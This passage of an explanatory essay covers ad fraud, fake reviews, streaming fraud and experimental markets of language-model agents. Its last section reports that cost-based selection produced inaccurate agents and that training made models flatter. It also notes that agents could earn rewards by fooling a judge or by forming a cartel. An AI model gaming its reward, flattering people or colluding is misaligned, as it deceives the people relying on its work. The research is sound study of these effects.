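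Wilbur and Zhu also find that websites commit less fraud when they are paid a share of advertising revenue instead of a fixed price per click, because fake clicks lower advertisers' bids and therefore the site's income. But one site among thousands bears very little of that loss. Baland and Ferroni's model of conduct in large industries has the same weakness.

Smaller intermediaries have even less reason than a large platform to check for fake traffic, because they have less reputation to lose. According to the indictment, in December 2016 an employee of an ad network sent an alleged fraudster a list of websites whose advertising space sold well and asked him to increase his traffic. The next day, one of his associates added ten of those sites to a list of sites to counterfeit. The network later paid the alleged fraudsters' company more than $340,000 for that month. The employee may not have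 known that the traffic was fake, but had no financial reason to find out.

Hiring a verification company does not always solve the problem. In March 2025 the research firm Adalytics reported that ads had reached even bots that openly identified themselves as bots, and that some of these ads came from advertisers that used verification companies. One of those companies, DoubleVerify, disputed the report and said that it removes such views from the bill afterwards.

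### Methbot and 3ve

Methbot is the ad fraud with the best financial evidence, because a court case exposed the group's own accounts. Its leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, ran a company called Media Methane that claimed to place ads on real websites. From September 2014 to December 2016, it instead loaded them on nearly blank pages, using rented servers set up to look like people browsing at home. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud* says the group used more than 2,000 servers and 765,000 internet addresses. The group claimed to sell ad space on the sites of more than 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*.

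On one day in October 2016, the group's control panel recorded 442 million offers of advertising space, 16 million fake views and $56,000 in revenue. The group therefore sold under 4% of the space it offered, at about $3.50 per thousand views. Victims paid more than $7 million over the whole scheme. Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds, or more than $4.8 million.

White Ops, the security company that exposed Methbot in December 2016, estimated that Methbot earned $3 million to $5 million a day. This estimate is better known than the $7 million total, but the two are hard to reconcile. At $3 million a day, Methbot would have earned $7 million in less than three days, but it ran for more than two years. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* gives both figures and credits the daily estimate to the Justice Department, whose announcement of the sentence doesn't contain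 it.

The estimate was almost certainly far too high, although the true total may be well above $7 million because prosecutors count only what they can prove. The estimate is 54 to 89 times what the group itself recorded for that day in October. In December Zhukov offered a potential partner 20 to 50 million views a day, which would have brought in $70,000 to $175,000 at $3.50 per thousand.

A jury convicted Zhukov of wire fraud and money laundering in May 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison that November. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million, about $1 million less than he had made from the fraud, so the forfeiture alone would have left him with a profit.

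The same indictment covered part of a second operation, known as 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), which used hacked computers instead of rented servers. Prosecutors alleged that its operators had access to 1.7 million computers at one time and received more than $29 million between January 2016 and May 2017, or about $56,000 a day, which happens to match the figure for Methbot's recorded day. The jury in Zhukov's trial did not have to decide whether the 3ve allegations were true. When the charges became public in November 2018, police had arrested three of the eight defendants in the two cases, according to White Ops, which helped Google and others shut 3ve down.

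### What a hijacked device earns

Methbot had to pay for its servers and addresses. A botnet shifts much of that cost onto the owners of the hijacked devices, as spammers' botnets do. Without that saving, 3ve might not have been profitable, because each of its computers brought in only about 3 cents a day. If the fraud made a computer use an extra 20 watts for ten hours a day, the electricity alone would cost its owner about 3 cents a day at a typical American price. So the owners may have lost about as much as the operators took in, in addition to what the advertisers lost.

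ZeroAccess, an earlier botnet, brought in similarly small sums per computer. It had infected an estimated 1.9 million computers by August 2013. Pearce and colleagues used data from a large ad network to find traffic sellers whose clicks collapsed when Microsoft tried to shut the botnet down that December. Most of those sellers' clicks had probably come from ZeroAccess. The researchers identified 54 such sellers with high confidence and extrapolated that the botnet made about a million fake clicks a day, costing advertisers roughly $100,000 daily. They stress that this estimate is coarse. The operators earned less than that, because search engines and resellers took their shares first.

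The newest case appears far more profitable, but the evidence is weaker. In July 2026, Falé's *The Fuyao Enterprise* described a network of cheap Android TV boxes that came with fraud software already installed. Falé, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, took over an expired web address that the boxes were still contacting and counted about 38,000 of them in a day. He estimated revenue of $47,500 a day, or $150,000 if the operators really had the 120,000 "AI digital humans" they advertised.

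| Network | Devices | Money per day | Per device per day | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess, 2013 | 1.9 million | about $100,000 | 5 cents | Advertisers' losses, extrapolated from one ad network |
| 3ve, 2016–2017 | 1.7 million | about $56,000 | 3 cents | Operators' revenue, alleged by prosecutors |
| Fuyao, 2026 | 38,000 | $47,500 | $1.25 | Assumed clicks and prices |

Falé assumed that each box earns $1.25 a day, with $1 from ten clicks and 25 cents from a thousand views. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the estimate was highly conservative because he could see only part of the network. That is a good reason to think he undercounted the boxes, but it doesn't support his figure for each box, which is nearly 40 times what each of 3ve's computers allegedly earned. At 3ve's rate, 38,000 boxes would bring in under $1,300 a day.

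The Fuyao operators cover their running costs in several ways. When the television is on, a box typically stops clicking on ads and lets paying strangers use its owner's internet connection. At least one in six boxes appeared in Bitsight's data on such services within a day, so this second income seems to be real. The operators also built a visual editor in which less skilled staff assemble fraud routines from ready-made blocks, which one of their developers said greatly reduced the company's costs. The advertising money goes to accounts held by shell companies, mostly in Hong Kong and Singapore, and Bitsight traced the operation to a company in mainland China.

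ZeroAccess's operators also changed their business when the rewards changed. Until 2011 the botnet mainly distributed fake antivirus software, which frightened people into paying to remove infections they didn't have. They switched to click fraud and cryptocurrency mining shortly before a crackdown closed most fake antivirus programs. This fits Baumol's view that the same people move to different work when the payoffs change, though here both kinds of work were harmful.

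### Websites written to carry ads

Methbot pretended to sell ad space on famous websites. More recent operations often own the websites they use to defraud advertisers, and language models have made such sites cheap to fill. In February 2026, Google and Integral Ad Science, an ad verification company, reported disrupting a network that combined its own sites with fake traffic. Integral Ad Science's *Inside Genisys* (2026) describes how apps on about 25 million phones and tablets opened web pages in the background, where the devices' owners could not see them. The pages belonged to nearly 500 sites, mostly machine-written blogs and news pages. The sites didn't need to attract readers because the apps supplied the traffic.

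Other operators use machine-written sites to attract real people. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network of these sites called AutoBait. DoubleVerify discovered it after the operators left their instructions to a language model in the sites' code. They had told the model to open each slideshow with whatever was most shocking. Each article cost them less than $2.25 to produce. Some of the sites used the lapsed web addresses of genuine sites, including that of a financial blogger who had died.

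An article this cheap needs few visits to cover its cost. Mediaweek reports that some pages had dozens of slides, with several ads that changed every few seconds. If a visitor sees 120 ads and each thousand ads earn 25 cents, the visit is worth 3 cents, and 75 visits cover the cost of the article. At Methbot's price of $3.50 per thousand, six visits would cover it.

Selling a real person's view of a nonsensical slideshow differs from the fraud of selling a bot's view, because the person sees the ads. But in both cases the advertiser has trouble checking what it bought, and honest publishers lose money. If the payment system counts only views, an article that took a reporter a week competes for the same money as one that cost $2.25.

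### Why estimates of total fraud disagree

Three companies that sell fraud detection have published very different estimates of the ad fraud rate. The table applies each rate to $294.6 billion, the figure for annual American digital advertising revenue that Spider Labs uses.

| Company | Share of traffic | Meaning of the share | Same share of $294.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider Labs | 4.81% | Average fraud rate in 2025 | $14 billion |
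| Fraudlogix | 20.64% | "Invalid traffic" worldwide | $61 billion |
| FraudScore | 54.3% | Traffic with signs of fraud, first half of 2026 | $160 billion |

Fraudlogix's *The State Of Ad Fraud 2026* (2026) gives the loss as about $37 billion of American spending "at risk", a figure the company calculated itself. FraudScore's *Mid-Year 2026* (2026) reports fraud as a share of traffic. Spider Labs' *New Analysis Finds 64.9% of Ad Fraud Comes From Repeat Actors* uses data from the company's own clients.

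Companies that sell fraud protection get their data from their customers, and advertisers with a serious fraud problem are more likely to become customers. The companies also count different things. "Invalid traffic" includes ordinary web crawlers, which aren't meant to steal money. Even a perfect count of fake traffic wouldn't show how much money was stolen, because filters reject some of the traffic before anyone pays and the rest may sell at a lower price.

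The largest numbers usually come from counting bid requests, which are only offers to sell and which a network can easily make by the billions. In 2025, HUMAN Security (formerly White Ops) reported on SlopAds, a network of at least 224 phone apps with more than 38 million downloads. According to Briefly's *Ad Tech Briefing*, the network generated 2.3 billion bid requests a day at its height. If those had earned as much per request as Methbot's did, the total would have been about $290,000 a day, which would still be a serious theft.

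Companies that sell fraud detection benefit from high estimates of fraud, which make protection look worth the price, while platforms benefit from low estimates and hold much of the data that could settle the question. Their estimates can differ even if both are honest. Wilbur and Zhu point out a more basic difficulty. If a researcher can detect a fake click, the advertiser might have detected it too and got its money back. Studies may therefore miss the fraud that costs advertisers the most.

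### Whether fraud fell or moved

Seller lists were a direct response to the kind of fraud Methbot committed. Since 2017 publishers have been able to post a file called ads.txt, which names the companies allowed to sell their advertising space. A buyer who checks the file can refuse an offer of *New York Times* space from a company the newspaper has never dealt with. The file doesn't help if the fraudster owns the website, since the owner decides whom to list.

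Many later schemes have used their own sites. According to HUMAN Security, which exposed the BADBOX 2.0 botnet in 2025, the botnet collected its money through nearly 1,000 gaming sites crowded with ads. This is consistent with the lists having pushed fraud from counterfeit sites to owned ones, but cheap machine-written content would have encouraged the same move, and nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

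Filters have made the crudest methods unprofitable. By 2014, as Pearce and colleagues noted, ad networks could easily detect hired clickers and simple scripts. The methods that survived looked most like ordinary people, and hijacked home devices are well suited to that. Because verification is imperfect, market selection removes only the fraud that filters can recognize, and operators put their money into the rest.

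Shutting down a fraud network can nearly stop its traffic. After Google removed the Genisys apps from its store, bid requests from a sample of them fell by more than 95% and stayed near zero. But Integral Ad Science is pessimistic, because developers whose apps Google has removed keep returning with new ones. It discovered Genisys while monitoring the aftermath of an earlier scheme it had exposed. Similarly, ZeroAccess's operators restarted their click fraud the same day Microsoft tried to stop it.

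A botnet's replacement can be much larger than the original. BADBOX had infected 74,000 devices when HUMAN Security exposed it in 2023. HUMAN's *BADBOX 2.0* (2025) reported a successor on more than a million devices, which the company's researchers think may have been a response to that exposure. HUMAN and Google disrupted part of it. In July 2025, Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) announced a lawsuit against the operators and reported more than 10 million infected devices. Some of that growth may come from better counting.

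The evidence shows that fraud moved from rented servers and hacked computers to phones and television boxes, but it can't show whether the total fell. Investigators write about the networks they find, so networks that disappear quietly or were never profitable go unreported. Prosecution removed Methbot's leader, but one conviction is too little evidence to show whether the prosecution deterred anyone else.

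A more radical change would be to pay only for sales. A fake view or click would then earn nothing unless the bot also bought something. Wilbur and Zhu explain that this has not replaced paying per click because it gives advertisers a reason to hide sales from the platform. The platform then has to verify the advertiser's sales, instead of the advertiser having to verify the platform's clicks. When Google tested the idea in 2007, it required advertisers to track sales with Google's own software.

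## Click farms and the sale of fake popularity

Click farms sell the appearance of popularity. A shop can buy five-star reviews, a musician can buy plays, and an influencer can buy followers to impress brands that pay by audience size. Unlike an advertiser cheated into paying for bots that view ads, a click farm's customer usually knows the popularity is fake and gets what it ordered, so it has no reason to check for real people. This harms honest competitors, who drop down the rankings, and everyone who uses those rankings to choose a restaurant or a phone charger.

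### From workers to phones to software

Early click farms relied on cheap labor. In 2013 *The Guardian* described workers in Dhaka, Bangladesh, who earned about a dollar for every thousand likes they produced by hand. Later farms used racks of phones. A platform can easily spot hundreds of accounts on one computer, but each phone has its own hardware identifiers and can have its own number, so the accounts appear to belong to different people. In 2017 Thai police raided a house near the Cambodian border and found hundreds of phones and more than 300,000 SIM cards, which three men were using to promote products on the Chinese app WeChat.

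Software can often generate fake followers without phones. In 2018 *The New York Times* reported that Devumi, an American company, had sold about 200 million Twitter followers using at least 3.5 million automated accounts. The average account followed almost 60 customers. Devumi charged $17 for a thousand followers, while wholesalers charged little more than a dollar. At the wholesale price, an account sold 60 times brings in about 6 cents, so creating and maintaining it must cost less than that. The wholesale price of a thousand followers was close to what a worker in Dhaka had earned for a thousand likes, so human labor was apparently already almost as cheap as software, and software's main advantage was probably scale.

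### What fake reviews do for a product on Amazon

Fake reviews cost far more than fake followers, because Amazon labels reviews from people who bought the product. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examines private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. The reviewer buys the product at full price, usually waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, often with photos. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24.

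Suppose a $25 product costs $8 to make and deliver, and Amazon takes a 15% fee. The seller receives $21.25, refunds the reviewer $25 and loses the $8 spent on the product, so the review costs $11.75 before any commission. That is almost 700 times Devumi's price for a follower. Amazon's check on purchases makes fake reviews expensive and keeps people involved in producing them, but it doesn't stop them.

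The trade was still large. On an average day between March and October 2020, about 23 of these groups were active, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared. In an article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the same researchers estimated that as many as 4.5 million sellers had used the groups in a year. This is probably much too high, because at the 2020 rate the groups would carry about 4.8 million requests a year, and sellers often post the same request in several groups.

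Research assistants picked requests from the groups over nine months, which gave He and colleagues about 1,500 products to follow on Amazon. Almost none came from well-known brands, but many already had a large number of reviews, and their average rating was slightly higher than that of comparable products.

In the weeks after a seller bought reviews, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average rating rose. The rating fell back within two to four weeks. Sales rank, a product's position among Amazon's best sellers, was still better after more than four weeks. But the gain ended when the seller stopped recruiting reviewers, and sales then fell significantly.

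A seller might also advertise or cut prices in the same weeks, so this pattern doesn't prove that the reviews raised sales. To test whether they did, the researchers used a short period in which Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews. Sellers who had bought reviews just before this period missed most of the benefit of the reviews, but otherwise behaved like sellers who had bought them at other times. Sales improved significantly more for the products that kept their fake reviews, which is good evidence that the reviews caused the increase.

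Some economists have argued that fake reviews can be harmless or even useful. A good new product may sell badly only because nobody has reviewed it yet, and a seller who expects satisfied customers has the most to gain from attracting the first buyers. Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in 2006 that, under some conditions, better sellers buy more fake reviews, which makes ratings more informative. If this were happening on Amazon, customers should have remained satisfied after the campaigns ended. Instead, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, even for new products, and those reviews focused more on poor quality. Ratings are only a rough measure of what customers lose, but most of these sellers seem to have been deceiving people.

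### Whether cheating spreads between rivals

Evidence on competition comes from restaurants. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) analyzed more than 300,000 Yelp reviews of Boston-area restaurants. They couldn't see who had paid for a review, so they used Yelp's filter, which hides reviews it classes as suspicious. The filter had hidden roughly 16% of the reviews.

A restaurant was more likely to have suspicious praise if it had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, cheated less. When a restaurant faced more competition, it became more likely to receive suspicious *unfavorable* reviews, presumably from its rivals. This fits Schaffer's argument about spite, which predicts sabotage mainly in small markets. A restaurant may have only a few close competitors nearby, so damaging one can bring in customers.

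The filter surely hides some honest reviews and misses some fake ones, but Luca and Zervas found similar patterns among businesses that a Yelp sting operation had caught trying to buy reviews. Their study shows that incentives matter, but it doesn't rule out other factors. WUWF (2013), a public radio station in Florida, reported that Luca was surprised that ethics seemed to play no part in who cheated. That conclusion is too strong, because the study didn't measure the owners' ethics.

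Saying that businesses cheat *because* their rivals cheat is a further step. Suppose two sellers each earn $2,000 a month and pay $1,200 of it in running costs. Either can spend $500 on a batch of fake reviews that takes $1,000 of income from the other. The possible results are as follows.

| | Seller's income if its rival is honest | Seller's income if its rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | $2,000 | $1,000 |
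| Seller buys reviews | $2,500 | $1,500 |

Buying reviews gains a seller $500 whatever its rival does, so competition alone is enough reason to cheat. The survival condition adds pressure when the rival cheats, because an honest seller then earns $1,000, which doesn't cover its running costs, and must start cheating or close. If both cheat, they spend a combined $1,000 a month on reviews and neither gains customers from the other.

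To show that cheating spreads from rival to rival, a researcher would have to observe a seller's behavior before and after a rival began to buy reviews, while the number of competitors stayed the same. Neither study does that. Luca and Zervas provide reasonable evidence that competition encourages sabotage, and He and colleagues show that cheating raises sales. Together, their findings make it plausible that cheating spreads this way.

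### How a fake stream takes money from other artists

Streaming fraud can be almost fully automatic, since one person can own the songs and run the software that plays them. It is profitable because most streaming services set aside a share of their revenue as a royalty pool and divide it in proportion to streams. At the French service Deezer, the pool is 70% of subscriber revenue, according to The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026).

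If the pool is P, real listeners play H streams and bots play F, the fraudster receives

P × F/(H + F).

Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $10 and play 700 songs a month. A fraudster then opens ten accounts at the same price and uses each to play 636 songs a day for 30 days.

| | Without the bots | With the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty pool | $7,000 | $7,070 |
| Streams | 700,000 | 890,800 |
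| Payment per stream | 1 cent | 0.79 cents |
| Paid to honest artists | $7,000 | $5,556 |
| Paid to the fraudster | $0 | $1,514 |

The fraudster has 1% of the accounts but takes 21% of the pool, and makes a profit of $1,414 after paying $100 for subscriptions. Honest artists lose $1,444. The $30 difference goes to the platform as its share of the new subscriptions. The external-cost ratio is close to 1, as for latency arbitrage. An artist with 1% of the real listening gets $56 instead of $70, and can't tell from the payment whether bots or other artists' new hits caused the drop.

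### Michael Smith's bots

The figure of 636 songs a day comes from Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician who ran a streaming fraud from 2017 to 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith*, he calculated in October 2017 that 1,040 accounts could each play that many, or about one every 136 seconds, for a total of 661,440 songs a day. He expected half a cent per stream, or about $1.2 million a year.

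At that rate, each account would earn about $95 a month. Smith mostly used family plans, which then typically cost about $15 a month for up to six people, or $2.50 per account. He paid people in the United States and abroad to register accounts under invented names, and at times had as many as 10,000 accounts. He used software on rented cloud computers to play the songs.

Smith's main difficulty was finding enough songs. If his 661,440 daily streams had gone to a ten-song album, each song would have had about 66,000 plays a day, and the platforms would soon have noticed. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote in 2019. He had tried using a publicist's catalog, and then selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough music. From 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied him with machine-made songs, thousands a week at first and eventually hundreds of thousands.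 They were a cheap way to spread the streams across enough songs to get around the platforms' filters.

In February 2024 Smith boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which is about 0.3 cents per stream. If he used 200,000 songs, each averaged about 20,000 plays in five years, or 11 a day across all platforms. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million streams for one month of 2023. At 0.3 cents each, those streams were worth about $240,000.

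His costs were modest by comparison. Between 2020 and 2023 he put $1.3 million of the proceeds, probably about 14% of his royalties in those years, onto debit cards to pay for the accounts. In 2019 two partners were each receiving 10%. Even after paying for cloud computing, he probably kept more than half. Unlike the sandwich bots on Ethereum, he didn't have to outbid rivals for each opportunity.

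Smith also carried on after being caught several times. In 2018 a distributor, a company that delivers music to the streaming services, warned him about suspicious streams and later told him it would remove his releases. A streaming platform accused him of fraud in 2019. He denied everything. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that distributes some songwriting royalties in the United States, did not stop paying him until 2023.

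Prosecutors charged him in 2024 with fraudulently obtaining more than $10 million. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. A judge sentenced him on October 6 to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

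Smith was sentenced to eighteen months in prison, though prosecutors had asked for nearly four years. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) describes the case as the first American conviction of its kind. Smith's lawyers argued that the fraud had no real effect on artists. Because artists are paid from a shared pool, this can't be true of them as a group, though the loss to any one artist may well have been tiny.

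### Machine-made songs on Deezer

Deezer began detecting fully AI-generated songs in January 2025 and has published the most detailed figures on them. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer removed the songs from its recommendations and playlists to see how many people would choose them unprompted. The table combines figures from Deezer (2026), Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, and TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI created uploads* (2026).

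| Date | Machine-made songs per day | Share of uploads | Share of all streams | Share of those streams found fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | not given | not given |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | about 0.5% | up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | up to 3% | up to 85% in 2025 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–2% | 85% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | 1–3% | up to 85% in 2025 |

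Deezer's figures don't quite support its conclusion that people upload these songs mainly to commit fraud, because they measure streams, not uploaders. One person with Smith's software could produce most of the fake streams while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody plays. The 85% is also from the worst month. And Deezer keeps the songs out of its recommendations, which reduces honest listening and so raises the fraudulent share. Some listening is certainly real. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of people have fully machine-made songs in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users think they have none.

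Most streaming fraud doesn't involve machine-made songs. Deezer found that 8% of all its streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Even if machine-made songs made up 3% of streams all year and 85% of those were fake, they would account for only 2.6 percentage points of that 8%, so at least two-thirds of the fake streams must have gone to other music. Deezer benefits from concern about machine-made songs because it sells its detection software to other companies, but by its own figures they appear to be the smaller part of the problem.

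### Slow filters, large fines and a different way to pay

He and colleagues found that Amazon eventually deleted about half the reviews of the products they followed, and the deletions seemed well targeted. But deletion took more than 100 days on average, and the sellers gained their extra sales in the first weeks. Deleting fake reviews sooner would probably do more to make them unprofitable than deleting a larger share of them late.

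Fake reviews were already illegal in the United States, but a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 lets courts impose fines that can exceed $50,000 per violation. The rule bans buying or selling fake reviews. It also bans buying or selling fake followers and views if the buyer should know they are fake and uses them to exaggerate their own importance for commercial gain. If a fake review brings a seller $50 in profit, a $50,000 fine cancels the gain on average even if courts impose it on only one fake review in a thousand.

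The risk may be lower in practice, especially for sellers in other countries. When the FTC settled with Devumi's owner in 2019, before the rule existed, he had to pay only $250,000 of a $2.5 million judgment. In December 2025 the agency sent warning letters to ten companies under the new rule. Nobody seems to have measured whether fake reviews have become less common since the rule took effect.

Deezer's main response to streaming fraud is demonetization. It excludes streams it identifies as fake from the royalty calculation, which returns the money to other artists. Since July 2026, it has also said it will delete machine-made songs used for fraud. Uploads have still kept rising, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that more than 42 million machine-made songs had been detected by August 2026. Uploads could keep rising even if demonetization works on Deezer,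 because distributors send the same song to many services at once. A fraudster who earns nothing on Deezer may still earn money elsewhere, and another upload costs almost nothing.

A more basic remedy is to divide each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber plays. SoundCloud has paid some independent artists this way since 2021. Under this system, the fraudster in the earlier example would spend $100 on ten bot accounts and get back only the $70 that their subscriptions added to the pool, however many songs the bots played. This wouldn't stop fraudsters who break into other people's accounts, because the real subscribers pay for those subscriptions.

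## Experimental markets that remove bankrupt language-model agents

Sellers of fake views and fake streams survive mainly because payers count clicks and plays without knowing who made them. It is hard to measure how much the payment rule matters in a real market, because prices, technology and law enforcement change along with it. Researchers have recently built small markets of language-model agents in which the researchers choose the payment rule and agents that run out of money are removed. The agents became much better at their work in some of these markets but almost useless in one.

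### Two ways to pay for arithmetic

In each of 25 rounds, Pilgrim and colleagues gave their twenty agents an arithmetic problem such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Any answer earned 100 units. In the token market described earlier, agents paid 1 unit per token and mistakes cost nothing. In the accuracy market, tokens were free but each wrong answer was fined 500 units. The researchers ran each market ten times.

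An agent that answers correctly with probability p in the accuracy market earns an average of

100 − 500(1 − p)

per round, which is zero when p is 80%. The token market's break-even point of 100 tokens had nothing to do with accuracy.

The first agents were far from meeting either standard. They solved 37% of the problems, so they lost an average of 215 units a round in the accuracy market, close to the 209 they lost in the token market. The pressure to change was therefore about equally strong in both markets, but it had opposite effects on accuracy.

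| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |

By the end, customers in the token market paid 1,000 units per correct answer, up from 270 in the first round. Customers in the accuracy market paid about 74 units, counting the fines as refunds.

The agents could not have planned this. They had no information about how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt, got no feedback on whether their answers were right, and kept no memory between rounds. The model that reworded the prompts had no information about the rules either. Yet by the last rounds, prompts in the accuracy market included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".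 The survivors happened to have prompts that suited their market, much as Alchian's travelers happened to take the right road.

The token market was still adapting when the experiment stopped. The average agent used 160 tokens per answer and was losing 60 units a round. About two agents went bankrupt there per round over the experiment, compared with 0.74 in the accuracy market. Selection also left little variety in the token market. In eight of the ten runs, every final agent descended from the same founder, whereas an average of five founding lines survived in the accuracy market. Probably only a few of the original prompts led to answers short enough for agents to survive.

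### Why accuracy fell although nobody priced it

A population can change without selection. The model that reworded the prompts might have tended to make them more elaborate, which would raise accuracy even if profit played no part. The Price equation's second term covers this kind of change. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a neutral control with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of other randomly chosen agents.

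Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%, and token use rose from 310 to 383. Neither change was statistically significant with ten runs, but both suggest that rewording favored longer answers. If so, rewording could account for about half of the improvement in the accuracy market. Final accuracy there was still significantly higher than in the control, but token use was not. The evidence from the token market is stronger, because accuracy fell to 10% even though rewording alone would probably have raised it.

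Accuracy fell because it was correlated with token use. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between an agent's average token use and its accuracy was 0.82. Differences in token use accounted statistically for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was 0.78 in the control, so selection did not create it. It comes from the way a language model does arithmetic. The researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could multiply five-digit numbers step by step only by writing out the steps, which used tokens.

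Pilgrim and colleagues chose the link between reasoning and accuracy because it was well known. Other correlated traits are harder to foresee. The researchers mention earlier work in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated tasks, and training a model to please people made it more flattering and less accurate. An owner who selects agents for one easily measured quality may not find out what else has changed until a customer complains.

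Pilgrim and colleagues present their work only as a demonstration that such selection can happen. They used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted some settings in a pilot. The agents never traded or communicated. One market had only the fine and the other only the token charge, so the experiment can't measure the effect of either one alone. They expect bad agents to do less well where customers verify the work, but note that in some fields customers can't or don't.

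The averages allow a rough estimate of what would reverse the result in the token market. A careful agent writes 443 tokens per answer and is right 94% of the time, while a brief one writes 160 tokens and is right 10% of the time. The careful agent spends 283 more units and makes 0.84 fewer mistakes per answer, so a fine of about 337 units per mistake would make the two equally profitable. The careful agent would then need about 463 units per answer to cover its costs, including fines, but customers were paying 100. Customers would therefore have to check the answers and pay more than four times as much.

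Charging agents for tokens need not reward bad answers if good ones earn enough. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five agents spent energy on every token and shut down when they ran out, unless another agent donated some. Only correct answers earned energy. The smallest models spent 0.03 units per token, so the 200 units earned on an easy question covered more than 6,600 tokens. When the agents competed, the three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds. The two larger ones spent more than they earned, even in a version that charged every model the same amount per token. Here the charge hurt models that wrote too much for what they earned. Since nothing copied the successful agents, the experiment shows only which agents ran out of energy, not what would have spread.

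### An auction for the right to act

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, removed bankrupt agents to build a better team. Each agent has a condition for acting, instructions, a fixed bid and a balance. At each step of a task, the highest bidder among the agents whose conditions are met acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it. The last agent to act collects the reward for the finished task.

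Suppose a planner bids 3, a calculator bids 5, a checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives if the answer is right | Profit if right | Profit if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Calculator | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Checker | 8 | 10 | 2 | −8 |

If the answer is wrong, only the checker loses money. But a checker that keeps paying 8 for worthless calculations goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the calculator. Losses therefore spread back to the agents that caused them, though this may take many tasks.

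Agents also pay rent from time to time, and the market removes those whose balance falls below zero. Some new agents are altered copies of rich ones, and others are corrected versions of agents that failed. A newcomer bids slightly more than the highest rival bid, so it wins its first auction and gets at least one trial.

Qi and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions this process drives bids toward what acting is worth. Take a situation that keeps recurring, such as a half-finished calculation. Let V be the highest average payoff that any possible agent could get by acting in it, counting both the reward and the next agent's payment. Let B be the highest bid among agents that win there again and again and never go bankrupt, and let ε be the most by which a newcomer can outbid its rivals. Then, with probability 1,

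V − ε ≤ B ≤ V.

The proof assumes that the situation recurs forever, with bounded payoffs that follow the same probabilities throughout. It also assumes that whenever B is more than ε below V, a nearly ideal newcomer has some chance of entering.

The upper limit follows from the survival condition. If acting is worth 10 on average, an agent that bids 11 loses 1 per win on average, and enough wins will bankrupt it whatever its balance. For the lower limit, suppose the highest surviving bid is 7 and ε is 0.5. A nearly ideal newcomer bids no more than 7.5 and earns about 2.5 per win. Early bad luck could bankrupt it, but it has some chance of never going bankrupt, like the agent in the earlier example that won $1 with probability 0.6 and kept its winnings. Because the situation keeps recurring, such newcomers keep arriving until one survives. This repeats until the highest bid is between 9.5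 and 10.

The least realistic assumption is that payoffs stay the same, since an agent's payoff includes the next agent's bid, which changes as agents come and go. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the process takes. More importantly, V is the best *payoff*, which matches the best work only if the final reward is accurate. If an agent could earn the reward by fooling whoever judges the answer, bids would rise toward the value of doing so. Qi and colleagues note that payments within a cartel of agents cancel out, so the cartel can avoid bankruptcy as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders.

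The experiments in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) based rewards on results. In a chip-design task, for example, only a design that beat the previous record earned anything. In the best-known result, agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in mathematics, compared with 51.9% for one unrestricted agent using the same small model. But the 57.0% comes from the best run, and the average run reached only 43.9%, below the single agent. The societies had only 10 to 17 agents, and the team still plans to compare them with single models on equal computing budgets.

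Their experiments on financial research are more useful for judging selection, because they removed one part of the market at a time.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete market | 52.5% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% |
| Without copies of rich agents | 33.5% |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% |
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% |

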